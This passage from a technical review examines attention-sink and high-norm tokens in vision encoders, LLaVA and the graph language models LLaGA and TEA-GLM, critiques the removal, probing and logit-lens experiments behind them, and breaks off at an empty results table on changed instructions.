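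Registers raised DINOv2's score on a segmentation benchmark from 46.6 to 47.9 and left its classification results about the same or slightly better. They had a larger effect on LOST, a method that uses an encoder's features to find objects without labels. On one set of images, LOST's score rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 with DeiT-III, but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP.

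In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues later traced the high-norm tokens to a small set of neurons. They added registers to already trained models without retraining, and the results were comparable to those of models trained with registers.

A further experiment casts doubt on the idea that registers serve as a working memory. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Mingjie Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced the hidden state of every register, after every layer of DINOv2, with its average over 10,000 pictures, so the registers held no information about the current picture. ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest model and stayed at 87.0% in the largest. The researchers conclude that registers act as constants that the attention step needs, much like the first token in a language model.

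This tests whether the encoder uses the information, so it bears more directly on the question than a probe does, but it covers only ImageNet categories, which the encoder can also determine from its other tokens. *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) reports that registers hold useful information that the class token lacks. A comparison in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) suggests that registers are an imperfect substitute for the high-norm patches they replace. Register features matched high-level concepts more closely, while high-norm patches related more to structure and texture. Ablating register features also disrupted the encoder's representations more, although this could happen even if the encoder needed only a constant from them.

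Mingjie Sun and colleagues ran a related test on the patches of CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. Setting its two largest activations to zero lowered accuracy considerably, but setting them to their averages made almost no difference. These activations are thus nearly the same for every picture, so any information about a particular picture must be in the rest of the hidden state.

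The number of high-norm tokens a study finds depends partly on how it defines them. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the tokens with the top 2% of norms in each model, so it finds some in every encoder, whereas a study using a fixed cutoff can find none.

### Encoder sinks in LLaVA

In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) followed high-norm tokens from the image encoder into the language model. Their main example was LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has a CLIP encoder. Most image tokens in that encoder have a norm below 60, but three to five per picture have a norm above 100. They call these ViT (vision transformer) sinks. The name "encoder sinks" distinguishes them more clearly from language-model sinks, which are image tokens that become sinks only inside the language model.

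The two kinds of sink have massive activations in different dimensions. Near the end of the language model, language-model sinks have large values in dimensions 1415 and 2533, the model's own sink dimensions. Encoder sinks have them in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, whatever the image or question. Luo and colleagues tracked how such dimensions arise in another model while its encoder stayed frozen. No dimension stood out while they trained only the projector. Soon after they began training the language model too, one dimension reached 44 and stayed the largest. The unusual tokens come from the encoder, but later training determines the dimensions in which they stand out.

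This distinction affects how to interpret earlier experiments. The score that Kang and colleagues used to find visual sinks checks only dimensions 1415 and 2533, so it probably misses most encoder sinks. Masking the tokens it selects is therefore a poor test of what encoder sinks do. Their method of redistributing attention might even strengthen encoder sinks, because tokens that already have more attention gain more. Luo and colleagues warn that this earlier work may have mixed up the effects of the two kinds of sink. The sinks that Zhang and colleagues studied depend mostly on the language model, so their key-edit results do not show what encoder sinks do either.

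Luo and colleagues also measured attention while the model generated answers to 1,000 questions about pictures. On average, an encoder sink received 1.13% of the attention, a language-model sink 1.27% and an ordinary token 0.15%. In three other models, encoder sinks received 3 to 30 times as much attention as ordinary tokens.

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 576 image tokens, and the ordinary ones, at 0.15% each, add up to nearly 90%. The figures therefore appear to be shares of the attention to the image, not of all attention. If so, four encoder sinks together receive about 4.5% of the attention to the image. Each gets six to seven times an even share, far below the factor of 100 that Zhang and colleagues required for a token to count as a visual sink.

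This attention shows only that the model gives weight to encoder sinks, although Luo and colleagues take it as a sign that the sinks are important to the output. Working out how much the sinks add to the attention output would also require the lengths of their value vectors, which are very short for the visual sinks in Qwen3-VL but not for those in Gemma-4.

### What encoder sinks store

Three further analyses examine what the tokens contain. In the first, Luo and colleagues mapped how much attention a token receives from each patch within the encoder. An ordinary token received attention mostly from its neighbours, while a sink received it from patches across the foreground or the background, depending on the attention head. They infer that sinks capture coarse, high-level context. But these maps show which patches attend to the sink. Finding where the sink's own content comes from would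 require maps of the attention from the sink to the patches.

In the second analysis, Luo and colleagues decoded image tokens into words, using 300 pictures of cats and 300 pictures of people. They blocked attention to the image tokens throughout the language model, so that no token could pick up content from another. They then ran the tokens through all the layers and read off the word that the model's final projection gave for each. Sinks often yielded words for the main object, such as "cat" or "person", and ordinary tokens did so much less often.

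This method has an advantage over applying the logit lens to a middle layer, because the hidden states pass through all the layers before the final projection. The word must come from what the token held when it entered the language model, so the information survives the projector in a form that the language model can turn into a word. The comparison with ordinary tokens is weaker evidence, since many of those come from patches that show no part of the cat. The decoding also does not show whether the model uses the information in these tokens in a normal run, where it could get information about the cat from the patches that show it.

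Linear probes show more exactly what the encoder's tokens contain. Luo and colleagues averaged the sink tokens of each image and compared the result with the average of five random ordinary tokens. The table shows the probes' accuracy for the CLIP and SigLIP encoders.

| Property | Chance | CLIP, ordinary | CLIP, sinks | SigLIP, ordinary | SigLIP, sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | 10% | 51.2% | 86.5% | 64.7% | 85.0% |
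| Brightness of the scene | 25% | 36.1% | 65.3% | 51.5% | 72.2% |
| Quadrant with the object | 25% | 29.5% | 31.0% | 28.0% | 34.5% |
| Number of objects | 25% | 44.7% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 59.9% |

As in DINOv2, sinks store what is in the picture and how bright it is, but hardly anything about where the object is.

### Answering with a handful of tokens

To test whether the language model uses the encoder sinks, Luo and colleagues gave it either only those tokens or only the other image tokens. They drew 600 questions from five benchmarks and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate how complex each picture was and how much the question depended on the whole picture. They called a question global if its picture was simple, and local if its picture was complex and the question was about details. With only the sinks, the model did well on global questions. On local questions, it did better without the sinks than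 with them.

An appendix gives scores for a version of LLaVA-7B that Luo and colleagues trained with two projectors, one for sinks and one for other image tokens. MME is a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, and MathVista tests mathematical reasoning with pictures.

| Benchmark | All image tokens | Only encoder sinks | No encoder sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME, position | 136.7 | 63.3 | 141.7 |
| MME, text in pictures | 130.0 | 130.0 | 132.5 |
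| MME, code reasoning | 55.0 | 72.5 | 57.5 |
| MathVista, geometry | 23.4 | 28.9 | 21.8 |
| MathVista, algebra | 26.7 | 31.0 | 23.8 |
| MathVista, logic | 13.5 | 21.6 | 13.5 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 69.6 | 65.3 | 68.9 |

Some of the apparent gains from using only sinks are weak evidence. An MME score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly plus the percentage of images for which it answers both questions correctly, so random guessing scores about 50 + 25 = 75. On code reasoning, the model scored 72.5 with only the sinks, which is no better than guessing, and even lower with all image tokens. Logic scores move in steps of 1/37, so the gain there is three questions.

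The differences in geometry and algebra are more credible because they rest on more questions. The score of 130 for text in pictures is well above guessing, which is surprising for tokens that supposedly lack local detail. But the comparison has no condition without image tokens, and a model can answer some questions from their wording alone. That control could show whether the sinks supplied useful content or whether leaving out the other tokens only removed a distraction.

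The evidence is clearer that sinks carry little information about position. With only the sinks, the score is no better than guessing, and without them it is slightly higher than with all tokens. Standard LLaVA-7B shows the same weakness. When it was given only the sinks, its counting score fell from 160 to 60, and its accuracy on questions about spatial relations fell from 67.1% to 51.1%.

Another experiment kept all the image tokens but moved the sinks to the front of the image, where every other patch can attend to them. In four models, MathVista scores rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points, and the average over four general benchmarks rose by at most 0.42. Moving the sinks to the end instead lowered one model's MathVista score from 62.9 to 60.2. This is some evidence that the models use the sinks, but the experiment didn't move random patches for comparison, so part of the effect could come from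 the reordering itself.

### A contrary result for the same model

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, also studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They sorted the image tokens entering the language model into three groups. About 60% are "alive" tokens with content specific to the picture. The rest are either sinks or "dead" tokens, and the dead tokens are highly repetitive and attract little attention. The researchers count encoder sinks among the tokens without content of their own and report that the language model "largely disregards" them.

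Their main evidence about what the encoder sinks contain is how similar the sinks are across pictures. They averaged the sinks within each of 1,000 pictures, and the cosine similarity between these averages was always above 0.99. They also searched the language model's vocabulary for the entry closest to the encoder sinks and found the fragment "igh", which has nothing to do with any picture.

However, sinks can have a cosine similarity above 0.99 and still carry specific content if a few large entries are the same for every picture. Suppose two sinks have the vectors (100, 5, 0) and (100, 0, 5), where the second entry stands for "cat" and the third for "dog". Their cosine similarity is 0.998, but a linear probe can tell them apart without error. Searching for the closest vocabulary entry can also miss this difference, because the large constant entries dominate the comparison.

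Luo and colleagues themselves report that the sinks have large values in the same dimensions for every picture. Their decoded words are compatible with the fragment "igh" because they read the token after all the layers of the language model have processed it, while Fan and colleagues read it at the input. The two sets of measurements are therefore consistent about what the tokens store, and the probes and decoded words are better evidence of this than the similarity.

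The claims about attention are harder to reconcile. Luo and colleagues report average attention seven times as high for encoder sinks as for ordinary tokens, and close to that for language-model sinks. Fan and colleagues state that high norms in the encoder do not lead to high attention in the language model, but they give no comparable figure. The two groups may have selected partly different tokens. Fan and colleagues select tokens with a norm above 75 in the encoder's last layer, although LLaVA passes on the output of the second-to-last layer. Luo and colleagues use a threshold of 100 and note that sinks are weaker in the last layer. An average over all layers and heads can also hide large differences between them. If neither of these explains the gap, the two results conflict.

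The findings conflict less than they seem to about whether models use these tokens. When Fan and colleagues removed the encoder sinks from the input, the average score over twelve benchmarks went from 52.7 to 52.8, and each of the four benchmark groups changed by less than half a point. The last column of the table above shows a similar pattern. In Luo and colleagues' own model, removing the sinks lowered the ScienceQA score by less than one point and raised the score for position.

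The sink-only experiments test whether these tokens are sufficient for an answer, and the removal experiments test whether they are necessary. A token that stores "cat" can be sufficient for a question about the main object but unnecessary if the patches that show the cat remain. In Luo and colleagues' table, the largest losses after removal are in algebra and geometry, at about two to three points, and Fan and colleagues tested no mathematics benchmark.

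The removal result would also be more informative with a random-removal control, which Fan and colleagues report for the dead tokens but not for the encoder sinks. In that control, they removed the same number of other tokens at random, and the average score fell to 50.1. If each picture has only a few encoder sinks, removing the same number of ordinary patches might not have lowered the scores either.

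Swapping encoder sinks between images would test more directly whether the model uses them. One could put the sinks from a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, leave the other tokens alone, and check whether the answers shift towards the dog. Neither group did this. The existing results show that encoder sinks in LLaVA store global content and that the language model can use it when given little else, but not that the model relies on it when all the patches are available.

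The answer may also differ for newer models. Fan and colleagues found no comparable clusters of repetitive tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL. Luo and colleagues found much weaker activations in InternVL2.5 than in LLaVA, which they attribute to InternVL passing on the last layer of its encoder.

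## Highly activated graph tokens that can be removed

A graph consists of nodes and edges, which link pairs of nodes. In a text-attributed graph, each node also has a text. Arxiv, Cora and PubMed, three graphs that researchers often use for tests, are citation networks. Each node is a scientific paper, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. In node classification, a model must name a paper's topic. In link prediction, it must decide whether an edge joins two given papers.

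A language model can read a graph described in words, but such descriptions quickly become long and repetitive. Graph language models instead compute vectors from the graph, called graph tokens, and insert them among the word tokens of the prompt, much as LLaVA does with a picture. Unlike image patches, which have fixed positions, the nodes of a graph have no natural order, so designers have to decide how many tokens to use and what each one represents.

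In *When Graph Tokens Sink*, Ding Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the graph tokens with the largest activations carry the information a model uses. They studied LLaGA and TEA-GLM, two models that pass graph tokens to Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Llama 2 7B. In both models, training changes only the parts that produce the graph tokens, not Vicuna's weights.

### How LLaGA and TEA-GLM encode a graph

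*LLaGA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) arranges a node's surroundings as a tree of fixed shape. The root is the centre node, which is the paper to be classified. Below it are up to ten of its neighbours, drawn at random, and below each of those are up to ten of their neighbours. Padding fills any empty places, including all those below a padding node. Read level by level, the tree gives 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 tokens, with the centre node at position 0. Link prediction uses one tree for each of the two papers, or 222 tokens in total.

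Suppose a paper has three neighbours, each with three neighbours of its own. The tree then contains 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 real nodes and 98 padding tokens. The centre paper may appear again at the lowest level, because it is a neighbour of its neighbours.

Each position $i$ in the tree gets a vector with two parts:

$$h_i = \begin{cases} [\,e(x_i),\ U_i\,] & \text{for a real node}\\ [\,0,\ U_i\,] & \text{for padding}\end{cases}$$

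Here $e(x_i)$ is a vector that a text encoder computes from the paper's text, and $U_i$ is a code for the position in the tree. The codes are eigenvectors of the tree's Laplacian matrix, $I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where $A$ records which positions are connected and $D$ how many connections each has. The tree always has the same shape, so the codes are the same for every graph. A small projector, the only part that Chen and colleagues train, maps each $h_i$ to a vector the size of Vicuna's hidden states.

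A padding token at a given position therefore enters Vicuna as the same vector for every paper, and this vector contains no text. The pattern of padding still shows how many neighbours a paper has, and a padding token can pick up content from earlier tokens inside the language model. Later models have kept this design. *Toward Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models with Reconstructive Graph Instruction Tuning* (2026), for example, uses the same template.

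*LLMs as Zero-shot Graph Learners* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) introduced TEA-GLM, which uses far fewer tokens. A graph neural network first computes a vector for each node by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. After two rounds, the vector also reflects the neighbours' neighbours.

Wang and colleagues train this network without labels. They make two altered copies of a graph by deleting random edges and blanking random features, and the network learns to give the same node similar vectors in both copies and different nodes dissimilar ones. A further training term compares the node vectors along the directions in which Vicuna's word vectors vary most. This is meant to make the node vectors easier for Vicuna to use.

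Finally, a linear layer turns the centre node's vector $u$ into a fixed number of tokens. Ding Zhang and colleagues used five:

$$t_k = W_k\,u + b_k, \qquad k = 0,\dots,4$$

The constant $b_k$, which linear layers usually include, is the same for every paper. All five tokens come from one vector $u$ of 4,096 entries, and each token also has 4,096 entries. A single token could therefore hold everything in $u$, and the five may largely repeat each other. The prompt also includes the paper's title as text, so Vicuna does not depend on the graph tokens alone.

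Ding Zhang and colleagues used the published version of LLaGA but trained TEA-GLM themselves on Arxiv. They tested it on Cora and PubMed without further training.

### Which graph tokens become sinks

Ding Zhang and colleagues identified graph sink tokens using the score $\phi$ from Kang and colleagues' study of LLaVA. The score measures a token's largest value in a sink dimension relative to the typical size of its entries. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 15, compared with 20 for LLaVA.

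A value of 15 is very large for one dimension out of 4,096, but it contributes only 15²/4,096, or about 5.5%, of the squared length of the normalised hidden state. In the first token of a text, a few huge entries contribute nearly all of the squared length. So a graph token can count as a sink while most of its hidden state still varies from paper to paper.

The sinks had unusually large values in very few dimensions. Dimension 1512 dominated in both models, on all three datasets and for both tasks, and dimension 2533 also stood out in LLaGA for node classification. Some spikes were bound to appear in these dimensions because the plots average over tokens that the researchers selected for having large values there. The recurrence of dimension 1512 in two models with separately trained projectors is more informative.

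*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* identified 1415 and 2533 as the sink dimensions in Llama 2 7B. Kang and colleagues showed that these dimensions stayed the same when Llama 2 was fine-tuned into Vicuna and Vicuna into LLaVA. Because dimension 1512 is not one of them, Ding Zhang and colleagues infer that its spikes emerge when graph information enters the language model.

However, LLaGA and TEA-GLM leave Vicuna's weights unchanged, so either the projectors write large values into dimension 1512 directly, or Vicuna already produces them there for certain inputs. Measuring this dimension for ordinary words in the same prompts would help show whether the large values have anything to do with graphs.

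In a smaller test of a third model, InstructGLM, the threshold was 10. The dominant dimension was 3840 on Cora and 3968 on the other two datasets.

In TEA-GLM, most sinks were at positions 0 and 1. LLaGA's sinks also tended to come early, but over a wider range. Its two strongest sinks were padding tokens on every dataset and for both tasks, and its centre node was never a sink. In the example above, positions 4 to 10 are padding. If padding tends to become a sink and many papers have fewer than ten neighbours, one would expect early sinks.

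The depth at which these tokens begin to stand out is less clear. Ding Zhang and colleagues scored the tokens at the second-to-last layer, according to a copy of their code's documentation. A token with a massive activation only in the middle layers would therefore not count as a sink.

### Attention on the graph tokens

Ding Zhang and colleagues also measured how much attention each graph token receives from the words of the question, averaged over heads and test papers. In TEA-GLM, the sinks were mostly at positions 0 and 1, but positions 2 to 4 often received more attention, especially in the lower and middle layers.

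In LLaGA, certain positions were bright for every word of the question and in every layer. Some of these were sinks, but on average the sinks were not consistently brighter than other graph tokens.

Activation size and attention therefore identify different tokens here, most clearly in TEA-GLM. This may be because graph sinks lack the first token's nearly constant key, which matches many queries. A graph token that only just passes the threshold has about 94% of its squared length in other dimensions, so there is little reason to expect its key to match those queries, especially if its largest value is in a different dimension.

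The prompt's first token can also still take up spare attention, so another sink is less necessary. Neither explanation has direct support yet. Comparing the keys of graph sinks with the first token's key, as in the experiments on image tokens, would test the first explanation.

The attention maps are also averages over heads, so a few heads could attend strongly to the sinks without this showing in the result.

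### Removing, swapping and moving the sinks

For the main experiments, Ding Zhang and colleagues ran the unchanged model to find the sinks for each paper, then removed the two strongest from the prompt. As a control, they removed two random non-sink graph tokens, repeating this with 15 random seeds. In a third condition, they swapped the positions of two sinks with those of two other random graph tokens, using five seeds.

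They also moved the sinks to the front of the graph tokens in LLaGA, but not in TEA-GLM, where the sinks are mostly at the front already. The table shows node classification accuracy in percent.

| Change to the graph tokens | LLaGA, Arxiv | LLaGA, Cora | LLaGA, PubMed | TEA-GLM, Arxiv | TEA-GLM, Cora | TEA-GLM, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 88.4 | 94.6 | 56.7 | 13.3 | 83.7 |
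| Two strongest sinks removed | 77.0 | 88.0 | 95.0 | 56.7 | 13.0 | 83.7 |
| Two random others removed | 74.4 | 80.5 | 89.2 | 44.4 | 12.8 | 83.4 |
| Two sinks swapped with others | 76.6 | 87.7 | 94.1 | 56.4 | 12.9 | 83.3 |
| Two strongest sinks moved to front | 77.0 | 87.6 | 95.0 | – | – | – |
| All sinks moved to front | 76.4 | 88.2 | 94.6 | – | – | – |

Removing the two strongest sinks changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The figures are consistent with test sets of 500 papers for LLaGA and 300 for TEA-GLM, so a 0.4-point change in LLaGA would be two papers. Removing two other tokens at random lowered LLaGA's accuracy by 2.6 points on Arxiv, 7.9 on Cora and 5.4 on PubMed, and TEA-GLM's by 12.3 points on Arxiv. On the other two datasets, TEA-GLM's accuracy hardly changed whichever tokens were removed.

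For link prediction, the contrast nearly disappears:

| Change to the graph tokens | LLaGA, Arxiv | LLaGA, Cora | LLaGA, PubMed | TEA-GLM, Cora | TEA-GLM, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 83.6 | 87.0 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| Two strongest sinks removed | 90.8 | 83.6 | 87.6 | 60.3 | 60.7 |
| Two random others removed | 90.8 | 82.0 | 87.1 | 59.2 | 61.4 |
| Two sinks swapped with others | 90.6 | 83.4 | 88.0 | 63.4 | 59.4 |
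| Two strongest sinks moved to front | 91.6 | 82.8 | 87.4 | – | – |
| All sinks moved to front | 89.8 | 82.0 | 85.2 | – | – |

On Cora, removing random tokens did more harm than removing sinks, by 1.6 points for LLaGA and 1.1 points for TEA-GLM. On PubMed, removing sinks did slightly more harm for TEA-GLM. TEA-GLM's results with random removal varied by more than two points between seeds, so neither TEA-GLM difference means much.

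Ding Zhang and colleagues conclude that graph sink tokens are not the main carriers of graph information. For link prediction, the evidence mostly shows that no pair of tokens matters very much. For node classification, the conclusion depends on which tokens were randomly removed.

### What the random removals took away in LLaGA

LLaGA's two strongest sinks are always padding, so removing them deletes two vectors that entered the model without any text. The random removals draw from all non-sink tokens, which include both padding and real papers. Removing the sinks should therefore do less harm even if activation size is irrelevant.

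The comparison is also uneven because the centre node, the paper that the model has to classify, is never a sink. Random removal can therefore delete it, but removing sinks cannot.

Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that this matters. They trained a version of LLaGA that receives only the centre node, and it scored 73.9% on Arxiv, 84.5% on Cora and 94.6% on PubMed. A model trained in the same way with the full tree of neighbours scored 75.9%, 87.6% and 95.1%. Including the neighbours therefore raised the scores by only about 2, 3 and 0.5 points.

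On every dataset, removing two random tokens lowered performance by more than that. On PubMed, the drop was 5.4 points, about ten times what the neighbours had added. A model trained with neighbours may depend on them more than a comparison with a model retrained without them would suggest. Still, losing two ordinary neighbours is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

Another possible explanation is that deletion disrupts the template. LLaGA assigns each place in the tree a fixed position in the sequence, and removing a token moves all later tokens forward. If the centre node is removed, its first neighbour takes its position.

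The other experiments suggest that such shifts have little effect on LLaGA's accuracy. Moving two sinks to the front pushes the centre node from position 0 to position 2, but accuracy fell by 0.8 points on Cora and did not fall on the other two datasets. Swapping tokens lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, even though the swaps also involved two random tokens that were not sinks. One reason may be that each token keeps its position code $U_i$ when it moves. So removing random tokens probably lowered accuracy because content was missing, and the centre node is the content most likely to matter.

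The centre node can account for the whole loss only if it was removed often enough. If only two of the 111 tokens were sinks, a random pair from the other 109 would include the centre node in 1.8% of cases. Even if every such removal turned a correct answer into a wrong one, accuracy on Cora would fall by only 1.6 points. For removal of the centre node to explain the full 7.9-point loss, the random pair would have to be drawn from about 22 tokens or fewer.

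This is possible if most of the padding counted as sinks. In the example with 13 real nodes, a random pair of real nodes includes the centre in 15% of cases. Link prediction provides a partial check. Losing the centre node should reduce accuracy less there, because a guess is right about half the time if half the pairs are linked. Even so, the observed losses of at most 1.6 points are small. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind of removed token would settle the question.

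Whatever the exact cause, the LLaGA result shows only that the model does not need two highly activated padding tokens. A real node with a large activation may matter more to the model.

Graph transformers apply attention directly to the nodes of a graph, without a language model. *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?* (Bismuth, 2026) examined them on molecules, where the nodes are atoms. In models that score attention with the usual dot product of query and key, removing the attention sink gave about the same error as removing a random node.

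In GRIT, a graph transformer with a different scoring function, the most attended nodes mattered to the predictions. GRIT rarely forms sinks, but when Bismuth replaced GRIT's scoring function with a dot product, the sink rate rose from 0.09 to 0.68 on the same graphs. Bismuth defines sinks by attention rather than activation size, so its results are not directly comparable with those for highly activated tokens. But the sinks on molecules were real nodes, and removing them did at least as much harm to the predictions as removing other nodes.

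### TEA-GLM without its sinks

TEA-GLM's result on Arxiv is a fairer test because the model has no padding and all five of its tokens come from the same vector. Its sinks are mostly at positions 0 and 1. In those cases, the random control removes two of the tokens at positions 2, 3 and 4.

The model's accuracy stays at 56.7% when the two sinks are removed and the three ordinary tokens are kept. Removing two of the three ordinary tokens instead lowers accuracy to 44.4%, so the sinks cannot make up for their loss.

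Shifted positions do not explain this difference either, because removing the sinks moves all the remaining tokens forward, while removing later tokens leaves the sinks in place. Attention was also the better guide to importance here, since the tokens at positions 2 to 4 received more attention than the sinks and mattered more.

Accuracy could stay the same even if some answers changed, as long as equal numbers of papers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Counting changed answers would be a more sensitive test.

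The tokens at positions 2 to 4 may also matter partly because TEA-GLM always received five graph tokens during training, each of which may include a constant part. Removing a fixed marker can make a language model's performance collapse even when the marker holds no information about the text, so the 12.3-point drop does not by itself show that the removed tokens held information about the paper.

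A comparison in *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (Petkar, K and colleagues, 2025) supports this caution. With Llama 3 8B as the language model, their version of TEA-GLM classified 73.1% of Arxiv papers correctly. Without graph tokens, the same language model reached 76.0% using only each paper's text and a trained prompt vector. The text is therefore enough for the task, at least for a model trained to use it, but the version of TEA-GLM that Ding Zhang and colleagues trained had come to depend on its graph tokens.

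Ding Zhang and colleagues' baseline on Cora is too low for a removal test to be informative. TEA-GLM classified only 40 of 300 papers correctly (13.3%), and removing the sinks reduced that number by one. Wang and colleagues had tested their own TEA-GLM on an enlarged Cora with more topics and reported 20.2%, compared with 15.6% for Vicuna without graph tokens. If Ding Zhang and colleagues used the same version, their model did worse than plain Vicuna. On the standard version, which has seven topics, random guessing would score about 14%. Either way, there is no sign that the graph tokens were helping, so removing some of them could hardly lower accuracy.

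PubMed is different, since 83.7% is a good score on that dataset. Wang and colleagues reported 84.8% for TEA-GLM and 71.9% for plain Vicuna, which suggests that the graph tokens help. Any three of the five graph tokens may be enough, because they all come from the same vector. The title in the prompt also narrows the topic.

A run without any graph tokens is needed to measure how much a model's performance depends on them. Wang and colleagues report that removing all graph tokens considerably lowered their own model's performance on both tasks. The same run on the newly trained model would show whether removing two tokens at a time could have revealed anything on Cora and PubMed.

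### Padding and attention to the sinks

To find out why question tokens attend to padding in LLaGA, Ding Zhang and colleagues compared the share of real nodes among each test paper's graph tokens with the average attention to the two strongest sinks. On all three datasets, the sinks received less attention when the tree contained more real nodes. They interpret this as the model shifting attention to padding when there is little graph content.

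The softmax can produce the same trend without any such adjustment. Suppose that every real node always has three times the unnormalised weight of a padding token. With 13 real nodes and 98 padding tokens, each padding token receives

$$\frac{1}{13\cdot 3 + 98} = 0.73\%$$

of the attention to the graph. With 60 real nodes and 51 padding tokens, the figure is 1/(60·3 + 51), or 0.43%. The padding loses attention simply because it competes with more real nodes, although the scores have not changed.

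The position of the padding also changes. In a tree with few neighbours, padding starts right after the first few tokens, but if the centre node has ten or more neighbours, padding can appear only at the lowest level. Comparing different papers cannot separate these effects. Researchers could instead take one paper, replace its neighbours with padding one at a time, and look at the comparison scores before the softmax.

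### New sinks after removal

The accuracy tables cover only the removal of the two strongest sinks. If a model has more, the remaining ones might serve the same function. Ding Zhang and colleagues also removed every sink they had detected and searched again to check whether new ones form, comparing where sinks appeared before and after.

In LLaGA, sinks came back and were spread over many positions instead of clustering near the start, so large activations are not tied to particular tokens in the tree. The accuracy test also does not rule out that LLaGA needs some highly activated graph tokens, because removing two sinks leaves other sinks or tokens that can become sinks. Similarly, when the marker before the first word of a language model's input is removed, that ordinary word sometimes becomes the sink.

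In TEA-GLM, the remaining activations shrank after the removal, and few tokens still passed the threshold. Together with the unchanged accuracy on Arxiv, this is better evidence that the model does not need graph sinks. Most of its sinks are at two positions, so removing the top two usually removes all of them, and no new ones appear.

### The word "paper" in the logit lens

Ding Zhang and colleagues also used the logit lens to see what TEA-GLM's graph tokens contain. They chose papers with sinks at positions 0 and 1 and recorded the most frequent top word for each graph token and layer. Most of these were word fragments, punctuation marks or general terms, and their probabilities were low. From about layer 20, the top word for the two sinks was often "paper" on all three datasets. Topic labels and terms for graph structure were largely absent.

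They conclude that the sinks hold a general signal about the domain, left over from training on Arxiv, and little information about the individual paper. A simpler possible explanation is the wording of the prompt. In Wang and colleagues' template, the graph tokens come directly after the phrase "Given the representation of a paper", so they can attend to these words and copy "paper" from them.

In late layers, the logit lens also tends to show the word the model predicts next, which may not describe the information the token originally carried. Replacing "paper" with "article" in the prompt would show where the decoded word comes from. So would blocking the graph tokens' attention to the text before them, as Luo and colleagues did between image tokens.

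The missing topic labels are also only weak evidence that the tokens lack this information. Linear probes suggest that the graph tokens as a whole do carry it. Petkar and colleagues trained a linear classifier on TEA-GLM's graph tokens before they entered the language model. On Cora and on CiteSeer, another citation network, the classifier's accuracy nearly matched the full model's.

The text alone was not enough on these datasets. Given a trained prompt vector and a paper's text, Llama 3 8B classified Cora papers by topic with 28.7% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for TEA-GLM. The graph tokens in those models evidently stored most of the information needed to identify the topic.

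Petkar and colleagues trained their models on each dataset, whereas Ding Zhang and colleagues used a model trained only on Arxiv, so the tokens in the two studies may differ. The probe also used all the graph tokens together. Probing the sinks and the other tokens separately in the model that Ding Zhang and colleagues tested would show whether the sinks store less information about the topic.

### Fairer comparisons

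The evidence best supports the narrow claim that a large activation in a graph token is no sign that the model needs that token. The padding in LLaGA and the sinks in TEA-GLM on Arxiv are both examples. The broader claim, that sinks hold less useful information than other graph tokens, so far rests on one dataset and one trained version of TEA-GLM. Ding Zhang and colleagues also conclude that current models do not turn graph tokens into a fully usable representation of the graph's structure, but this goes beyond these experiments, most of which measure the effect of two tokens at a time.

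For LLaGA, the most useful control would compare the effect of removing two padding tokens that are sinks with the effect of removing two that are not, all from the same level of the tree. If the effects are the same, activation size adds no information beyond the fact that a token is padding. Researchers could run the same comparison on real neighbours, leaving the centre node in place in both tests. Overwriting a token with the padding vector for its position, instead of deleting it, would keep the rest of the template in its original position.

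LLaGA also has a version without padding. In its second template, Chen and colleagues summarise each level of the neighbourhood in one vector by averaging:

$$h_v^{i} = \frac{1}{|N_v|}\sum_{w\in N_v} h_w^{\,i-1}$$

$N_v$ is the set of neighbours of node $v$, and $h_v^0$ is the vector for the node's own text. Four such vectors replace the 111 tokens, and accuracy is about the same as with the tree (76.0% on Arxiv, 89.3% on Cora and 94.8% on PubMed). Any sinks in this version would carry text from real papers, so removing them would better test whether conspicuous tokens matter.

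TEA-GLM's five graph tokens form ten pairs, so one could remove each pair in turn and report the accuracy for all of them. Swapping tokens between prompts would then test whether the model uses the sinks' content or whether their presence alone matters. The published swaps only moved tokens within the same prompt, so all the information about the paper was still there. If one instead replaced the sinks with those from a paper on another topic and left the other three tokens unchanged, a shift in the answers towards that topic would show that the model uses what the sinks contain.

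## Attention to graph inputs and use of graph structure

A heat map may show that a language model attends to a graph, but not whether the connections between nodes affect its answer. Researchers have tested for such an effect by changing either the instruction that comes with the graph or the graph's edges. *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (Zhongjian Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods on the published versions of six graph language models: LLaGA, TEA-GLM, InstructGLM, GraphGPT, GraphTranslator and GOFA.

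### Changed instructions

Each model had learned to classify nodes using a single fixed instruction. GTEval, a test suite by Zhongjian Zhang and colleagues, changes this instruction in four ways and leaves the graph tokens unchanged.

| Change | Example for a paper on machine learning | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "classify the center node into 40 classes" becomes "classify the central node into one of the 40 given categories" | The correct topic |
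| New labels | "Machine Learning" becomes "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" | The correct new label and no old one |
| Reversed question | The model must name the least probable category | Any answer except the correct topic |
| Unrelated sentence | Ducks are planning a concert in the park | An answer without any topic |

They wrote ten versions of each change and averaged the results. The score for the reversed question includes only nodes that the model classified correctly under the original instruction. The table shows percentages averaged over each model's datasets.

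| Model | Original | Rephrased | New labels | Reversed | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
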